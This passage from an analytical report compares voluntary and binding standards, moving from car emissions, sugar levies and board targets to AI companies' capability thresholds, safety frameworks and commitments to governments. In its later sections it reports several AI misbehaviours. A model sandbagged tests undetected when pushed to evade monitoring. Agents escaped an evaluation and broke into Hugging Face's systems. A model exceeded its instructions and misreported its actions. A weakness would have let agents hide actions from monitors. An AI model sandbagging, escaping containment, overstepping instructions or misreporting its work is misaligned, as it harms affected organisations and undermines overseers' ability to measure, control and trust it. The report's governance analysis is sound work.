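| Year | Average official emissions, g/km | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 185 | No agreement |
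| 2001 | 170 | Voluntary target |
| 2007 | 159 | Commission announces that it will propose a law |
| 2009 | 146 | Law adopted, but not yet binding |
| 2015 | 120 | Law fully in force |

Emissions fell by about 2 grams a year up to 2007 and by about 5 grams a year afterwards. Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* reports that most of the early progress came in the late 1990s and that emissions had barely fallen since 2001. An EU official it quotes expected European carmakers to miss the target only narrowly, with an average of 145 to 148 grams in 2008. The average for all new cars that year was about 154 grams.

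The agreement was weak partly because it set a single average for the whole association. A company that spent money on efficient engines shared the credit with those that did not, which is another case of the shared reputation problem. The threat of a law also lost credibility. Transport & Environment (2007), a campaign group, records that the EU had postponed its own broader goal of 120 grams three times. A carmaker in 2003 had good reason to think that the EU would postpone a law as well.

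By November 2006 the Commission had confirmed that it would seek legislation, and the carmakers objected, according to IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006). The European Union's regulation (2009) set a mandatory average of 130 grams. Each manufacturer had a target adjusted for the weight of its cars, and from 2012 it had to pay for every gram over that target on every car it sold. The industry reached the average in 2013, two years before the law applied to all new cars.

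The drop between 2007 and 2009 came before anyone could be fined, as would be expected if carmakers were responding to the threat of regulation, since they design models years before selling them. But fuel prices also peaked in 2008, a recession followed, and several governments paid drivers to scrap old cars and buy small new ones. Some countries had also begun to tax cars by their CO2 emissions. We cannot tell from the evidence how much of the drop came from the approaching law.

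A more serious problem with the later figures is that carmakers learned to exploit the laboratory test used to measure emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted 9% more than their official figure in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Applying those gaps to the averages in the table gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years, but real emissions fell by only about 8%. The law may have lowered test results much more than emissions on the road.

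The voluntary agreement had side effects. DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreements calls them an important factor in Europe's shift to diesel cars. Diesel engines emit less CO2 per kilometre than petrol engines, but at the time they produced more lung-damaging pollutants, which the CO2 target did not penalise.

### Sugar in food and sugar in drinks

In 2016 the British government set a voluntary target for some sugary products and announced a binding measure for others. It challenged food companies to cut the sugar in biscuits, breakfast cereals, yoghurts and other foods popular with children by 20% by 2020. Officials published progress reports and said they would consider other measures if the industry did too little. The binding measure was a levy on sugary soft drinks, which took effect in April 2018.

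The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, the government body that evaluated both in 2022, reported the results for retailers' and manufacturers' own products.

| | Foods in the voluntary programme | Drinks subject to the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | 20% less sugar by 2020 | None, but drinks with at least 5 g per 100 ml pay the levy |
| Cost of falling short | Publicity and a vague threat | 18p or 24p a litre |
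| Change in average sugar content, 2015 to 2020 | −3.5% | −46% |

The levy made it easy for companies to calculate how much tax they would save by cutting sugar. The maker of a drink with 9 grams of sugar per 100 ml owed 24p a litre, but owed nothing if the drink had 4.9 grams. Companies had two years' notice, and many changed their recipes before the levy began.

But drinks are much easier to change. A manufacturer can replace sugar with a sweetener and make up the volume with water, whereas sugar provides much of the bulk and texture of a biscuit or chocolate bar. Diet drinks were also already popular. Results within the voluntary programme support this explanation. Sugar fell by 15% in breakfast cereals and 13% to 14% in yoghurts, where companies can reduce it gradually without redesigning the product. These companies faced the same weak pressure as biscuit makers but probably had lower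 costs.

The difference between 3.5% and 46% therefore cannot all be credited to the levy. Comparing drinks with the foods that were easiest to change is fairer, and still shows a gap of about 30 percentage points, but it cannot separate the effect of the levy from that of drinks being easier to reformulate. The 3.5% does not measure the effect of the voluntary programme either, since some companies would have reduced sugar anyway as customers became more concerned about it.

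### Women on British boards: a target that companies met

In February 2011 Lord Davies recommended in a report for the British government that women hold at least 25% of the board seats at the 100 largest listed companies by 2015. They held 12.5% at the time. Companies that stayed below 25% broke no law and faced no fines. Davies's final report, in October 2015, put the share at 26.1%.

Before the target, the share rose from about 10.5% in 2005 to 12.5% in 2010, or 0.4 points a year. After the target, it rose by almost 3 points a year. In the United States, which had no national target, the share at the 500 large companies in the S&P index rose from about 16% in 2010 to 20% in 2015, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. The rise in Britain clearly sped up, but the target arrived together with a campaign by company chairs, pressure from investors and a new duty to report on boardroom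 diversity.

The threat of regulation is an obvious explanation. Davies told companies that the government should reserve the right to act if they made too little progress. Norway had already imposed a 40% quota and could, as a final penalty, dissolve companies that didn't comply. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a 40% goal for non-executive directors across the EU. British companies could see what a binding rule would look like, and many of their leaders openly opposed one.

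The threat of a quota may have sped up the first stage, but it is unlikely to explain most of the change, because progress continued after the threat faded. The European proposal stalled for years, and in June 2016 Britain voted to leave the EU. Yet by early 2021 women held 36% of the seats, ahead of a new voluntary target of 33%. The yearly rise had slowed from almost 3 percentage points to about 2, but was still several times faster than before 2011. The threat never disappeared completely, because a British government could still have passed its own quota.

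The target was also easy to meet. The 100 companies had around 1,100 board seats in total, so they needed roughly 140 more women, whom they could appoint as other directors left. Most of the new directors were non-executives, who attend board meetings but do not run the company. By 2015 women held about 31% of non-executive seats and under 10% of executive ones. A later target for women to make up 33% of senior managers, also due in 2020, was harder because companies had to promote or recruit far more people. They narrowly missed it, reaching 31%.

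The sharp break from the earlier trend shows that the target required boards to change what they had been doing, though the change placed little burden on them. Downs and colleagues would call the promise undemanding, which is too simple because it overlooks that change. Anyone could also count the women on a board from its annual report, so a company could not falsely claim to have met the target. In the cost-benefit model, r was high, c was low and faking was nearly impossible, which are good conditions for a standard without sanctions.

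### A standard that nobody could check in time

Some results, unlike the number of women on a board, take years to appear. New Zealand's Building Act 1991 led to a code that replaced many detailed construction rules with required results, such as walls that keep out enough water to prevent damage. The code was legally binding, and councils or private certifiers inspected new houses. But inspectors could not tell during a visit whether a wall would stay dry for 15 years. Many builders used smooth cladding with no gap behind it for water to drain away, often over untreated timber, which rotted when water got in. In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of about NZ$11 billion. Many of the responsible building companies had closed by then, so owners and councils paid much of the bill. Larger fines would have done little to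 prevent this, because for years neither the builders nor the inspectors knew which houses had failed.

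## What AI safety thresholds require and who can change them

AI companies, like New Zealand's builders, may not see a failure until it is too late to prevent the damage, which for an AI model could be a catastrophic cyberattack. They therefore measure what a model can do and promise stronger safeguards once it reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI recently applied its highest cybersecurity threshold for the first time.

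### OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

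- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, known as *zero-day exploits*.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Neither condition contains a number. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a target must be.

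OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might get past the refusals, and gives that version the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

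On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, Astra. It placed Astra at that level on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

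The expert tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability extended to "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the duties attached to the Critical level could have used the same wording to argue that it did not.

OpenAI's leadership makes the judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends a course of action, and the chief executive or a designate decides. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and can decide without the group. The company's board can reverse a decision. OpenAI can ask outside experts for evidence or opinions, but they have no vote under the framework.

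Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. The 2025 framework lists security practices for the High level but none for the Critical level, so the rule was then a promise to stop until OpenAI had written some. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

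On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. Two weeks later it placed Astra at the Critical level using the existing definition. In its announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing attacks with Astra, and detect and contain harmful actions by Astra itself. After pausing some training, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. The framework has no rule about how detailed a Critical standard must be or where OpenAI must publish it, so OpenAI could treat the announcement as the specification that the halt rule requires.

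OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining risk in a particular case, and the company can amend its Preparedness Framework through the same internal process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, finds that the framework is better organised than its predecessor but commits OpenAI to little, because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

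### The same questions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no cybersecurity threshold in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, so a model with Astra's hacking ability would not cross a threshold on that basis alone. The policy's four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research.

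The threshold for automated research is the most precise. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. AI development also reaches it if the pace of progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). At double the pace, one year brings two years' gains, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). But Anthropic still has to judge how much of the change automation caused, and it admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

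Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. It calls the framework's thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert levels so that tests give a warning before a model reaches a threshold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control |
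| Who judges the result | Chief executive or designee, advised by an internal group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until a standard exists | The company's own planned safeguards and a published risk analysis | A response plan, and an approved safety case before public release |
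| Who can change or waive it | Leadership, subject to reversal by the board | Chief executive and officer propose changes, board approves them | Google |

Anthropic gives people outside its management a somewhat larger role than OpenAI does. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can demand an outside review of a risk report. Both the trust and the board must approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models already posing similar risks. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

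### How a threshold differs from a school target

A school has done what is required once it reaches its target, whereas an AI company's duties begin when its model reaches a capability threshold. A school may therefore try to inflate its score, while an AI company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards has a reason to record a low one. The company could test the model with poor tools, or interpret the threshold so strictly that no model reaches it. English ambulance services had a similar opportunity when they decided which calls counted as life-threatening.

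Another difficulty is that a model may deliberately underperform in tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when Astra was instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a model did this without instruction, a company could honestly but wrongly report that the model was below a threshold.

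In Brazil, a federal institute calculates each school's score, but an AI company usually writes the standard, runs the test and marks it. Outside organisations may test the model as well, but the company decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can't look up whether a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk the way they can look up whether a Brazilian school reached 6.0, so they may not know whether the company has kept its promise.

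A company can also rewrite its own standard when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, whereas Brazil kept the same school targets from 2007 to 2021 although many schools missed them.

The cost-benefit model used for schools and hospitals did not let a unit weaken its standard. With v = 3 and a reputational reward of r = 4, a unit acts if the cost is no more than 7, so 35% of units act when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20. If a unit can weaken its standard and still keep half of the reputational reward, meeting the original standard adds only 2 in reputation. The unit then acts only if the cost is no more than 5, and the share falls to 25%. If everyone noticed the change and treated it as a failure, the share would stay at 35%.

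### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise about its own conduct. In the May 2025 version, the policy was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

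Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this pledge. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations if its rivals do not.

Those recommendations include many of the hardest safeguards. At the threshold for automated research, for example, a developer should have a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal its model and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies, but not the highest-priority operations of the most capable ones. The developer should also have controls that its own chief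 executive could not bypass.

Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is less demanding. The company promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its important AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with some outside review. It broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

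Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem: if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. This argument depends on how much the careless developers' risk grows when the careful one pauses. In an invented example, four developers have equal market shares. The careful one's models create 1 unit of risk and each of the others' create 3, for a total of 10. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to the other three, their business and risk grow by a third, and the total rises to 12.

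But if the pause led the others to slow down or add safeguards, and this cut their risk by more than a sixth, the total would fall below 10 units. Pausing would also help if most of the risk came from building a dangerous model rather than from how many people used it. The other three would then still create 9 units, and the careful developer would create none. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when its rivals would ignore a pause and soon build equally capable models.

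The policy still requires Anthropic to delay, but mainly when delay would put it at less of a disadvantage. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. This requirement ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic has also made commitments for when it can be confident that rivals are following the industry-wide recommendations.

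Critics of the change can reply that a promise to pause is most useful when a company has much to lose by pausing, since it wouldn't need a promise otherwise. If every developer waits for the others to pause, none will. Anthropic also conceded that it gave up the pledge in anticipation of a situation that had not yet arisen, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

The strongest point in Anthropic's defence is that the old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. A pledge that a company expects to abandon under pressure can mislead governments into thinking regulation is unnecessary. Anthropic is more candid about this in the new text, but staff and critics now have less to hold the company to.

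None of the later versions listed on Anthropic's website restores the unconditional pledge (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, without creating a duty to do so. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the trust the power to demand reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

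Some earlier revisions also made the rules easier to meet. Anthropic once finished tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover, and later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

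Such changes may be sensible, because nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But a company can describe almost any relaxation of its rules as learning from experience. Anthropic says it will try not to lower its safety goals simply because it cannot meet them. It also publishes old versions of its policy and a record of changes, which makes any weakening easier to see. That may be the main protection when a company can amend its own policy.

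### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has kept its rule about halting development, but it can relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. The clause applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
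- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition limits a race to the bottom. If two companies had the same clause, neither could use it to adopt weaker safeguards than the other. But if a third company had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs a long way. The first condition may also be easy to meet, because once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, a second one may add little to the total risk. OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and it did not invoke the clause when it released Astra.

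Google DeepMind similarly warned in February 2025 that its use of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have thus tied some of their safety promises to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI is the most specific about what it must do before it relaxes a safeguard.

In August OpenAI promised a revised framework, which had apparently not appeared by late autumn. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way, but OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November the company published separate safety measures for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and has a system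 to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second limit is closer to a performance standard than anything in the Critical threshold, because someone can time how long a stop takes.

OpenAI has also moved towards Anthropic's view that one company can't hold back alone for long. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a proposal for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

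### Promises to governments

Governments have asked AI companies for voluntary commitments since 2023, when the Biden administration obtained them from seven companies in July and eight more in September. The companies promised to protect unreleased models from theft, publish information about what their models could do, and test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. The commitments did not set a level of danger at which a company had to stop.

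At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

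The Seoul commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals pressed ahead, so Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's clause are both hard to reconcile with them. But the commitments let companies set their own thresholds and change them later, and no government could penalise a company for breaking them.

The most recent agreement does not require thresholds. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by a law firm, describes four layers of control:

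1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

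The accord is voluntary and has no penalty. It says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That could help with the collective action problem that worries Anthropic, but Crowell & Moring warn that it may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

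Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

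These milestones make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But they concern a company's organisation and procedures, like the management systems that auditors certified under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. None of them limits how dangerous a model may be. The companies also agreed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

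## How AI companies have behaved under thresholds without outside enforcement

The White House accord is too recent to have a record, but AI companies made earlier promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have checked both sets, mainly by examining what the companies published. There is less evidence of what companies do when a model comes close to a threshold. Most of it comes from OpenAI, which paused training, restricted one model and shelved another between July and October 2026.

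### What companies disclosed about the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, rather than leaks or news reports, showed by the end of 2024 that it had met the indicator.

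| | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 52% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Average for security of model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The paper's main text gives an average of 22.9% for this commitment, but the company scores it reports average 17%.

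These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do, so they can be too low or too high. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help thieves. If 12 of the 16 companies restricted staff access to their weights but only four said so publicly, the study would record 25% instead of 75%. A company may also earn a point by describing a policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

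Vague commitments made even the disclosures hard to score. Two researchers independently judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

The 52% average therefore does not mean that companies kept half their promises, and it does not measure the effect of the commitments, because the study has no scores from before July 2023. Some of the highest scores were for things companies had other reasons to do. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, while only Google and Inflection documented that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The score for labelling is high partly because companies that make no images or sound got those points automatically.

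Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. The forum may have helped its members by publishing technical guidance. But its six members include several of the largest AI developers, so, as with Responsible Care, the gap may partly reflect which firms join. The first seven companies to sign the commitments also scored well, averaging 69%. Wang and colleagues suspect these companies' business practices fitted the commitments better.

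### Who published a framework after Seoul

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish one by February 2025, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed nine of the 20 as lacking a framework in March 2025 in its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so 11 had published one. Nvidia later became the twelfth. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also counted 12 in December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still gave that number in June 2026.

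Sixty percent of the signatories had kept their promise to publish a document. More than a year after the deadline, only one of the companies that missed it had caught up. The eight others include Mistral AI, Inflection AI, three Chinese companies, IBM and Samsung. IBM and Samsung did publish something, but METR describes IBM's document as a summary of its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's as a framework for AI that runs on devices.

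The Seoul promise had no penalty, but it probably led some companies to publish frameworks, since 11 had done so within about a month of the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the summit. That leaves at most ten of the other 18 companies that could have published because of it, and some of those may already have been writing a framework.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

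In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Aviation developed its safety practices over decades of learning from accidents, whereas AI companies are writing rules for abilities that models may not have yet. Competitors' commitments are a fairer standard. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

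Much of the weakness lies in vague language. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Critics can hardly show that a company has broken such a commitment, so the reputational reward r in the cost-benefit model gives the company little reason to act.

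Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific in later versions, without clear justification. When a company does not publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has revised its commitments sensibly or backed away from them. A stated limit on risk would help, because the company would have to change it publicly before accepting more risk.

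A company with a high score may still break its commitments, or even remove them from the document. Anthropic had the highest score, and early the next year it withdrew its pledge to pause.

### Thresholds reached without a breach

How companies act when a model approaches a threshold is better evidence of whether thresholds matter. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, it improved the security of the model's weights and made the model more resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The next month OpenAI described similar preparations as its models approached the High level for biology.

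Both companies gave the threshold as their reason, without pointing to an accident or a new law. This suggests that a threshold can prompt action before anything has gone wrong. But a company about to sell a model that might help someone make a biological weapon has good reasons to add safeguards even without a threshold. Anthropic's step was also less demanding than a pause, because it still released the model and had relaxed the security standard earlier that month.

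### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's thresholds faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that the company was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was developing at the time, was not one of the models involved.

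Over the next three months OpenAI delayed or restricted its work several times.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The breach |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra might be at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra but restricted its most advanced cyber functions | Astra was at the Critical level |
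| After 20 September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet |
| 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions |

Some of these measures were expensive. OpenAI reported that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If half the computing in a training run went on monitored activity, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might block customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

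Most of this comes mainly from OpenAI's own accounts, and the company has an interest in appearing careful. In an outside review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A company can therefore describe its monitoring honestly and still overstate how much it detects.

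### Separating the threshold from the breach

In August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. The breach better explains the two-week pause in training. OpenAI says it paused after the breach to harden its systems, and it had not yet concluded that any model might be Critical. The framework's rule for High models requires safeguards before release but does not require a halt in training.

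The threshold explains more of what happened in August. OpenAI was already pausing some of its work on Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical. Because the framework had already defined that level, staff did not first have to argue about which abilities should worry them.

OpenAI's monitoring rules allow a rough comparison between models on either side of the threshold. OpenAI required monitoring of training and tests that used tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work inside the company. OpenAI had suffered the same breach and faced the same regulators in both cases, so those pressures alone do not explain the stricter rule for Astra. But Astra was also more capable, and a cautious company might have monitored it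 more closely even without a written threshold.

The threshold stopped only some of the work on Astra, since training that already met the new requirements continued. The main pause ended on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it formally placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI released the model 27 days after it first announced that it could not rule out that level. Since OpenAI did not publish an earlier release date, we cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

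OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although the level's wording was vague enough to argue that the model fell short. A company that treated its framework only as public relations might have made that argument. But a lower rating would have attracted suspicion after the August announcement, and the Critical label may have helped OpenAI commercially by advertising the model's power. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more users who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

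### Publicity, the law and money

The July breach could change OpenAI's behaviour in two easily confused ways. It damaged the company's reputation, and it taught OpenAI that its containment did not work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says the breach showed why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. An engineer who learned this would want to fix the problem even if no newspaper reported it.

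OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, which suggests that publicity was not the only motive. A company that paused only to reassure critics would probably have announced the pause at the start, when public concern was greatest. However, OpenAI could still have expected to get credit for it later.

Fear of legal consequences could also explain OpenAI's behaviour. Breaking into another organisation's computers can lead to lawsuits and government action, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Since January 2026, Californian law has also required large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million. OpenAI therefore faced possible sanctions as well as its own threshold, although the maximum fine is small for a company of its size.

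OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release Astra and to restrict it. A pause lets rivals catch up, but a cyberattack by a customer using Astra, or by Astra itself, could cost OpenAI far more than a few weeks of sales. Restricting the most dangerous functions reduced that risk while allowing OpenAI to sell the rest of the model. OpenAI could have reached the same compromise by weighing costs and benefits, even if its framework had contained no threshold.

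OpenAI says its later pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that the company cited the pause as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage because it was arguing for common standards that would remove it.

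### A time limit that OpenAI apparently missed

One of OpenAI's August rules is unusual because it contains a number that outsiders can compare with the company's conduct. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the monitors found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

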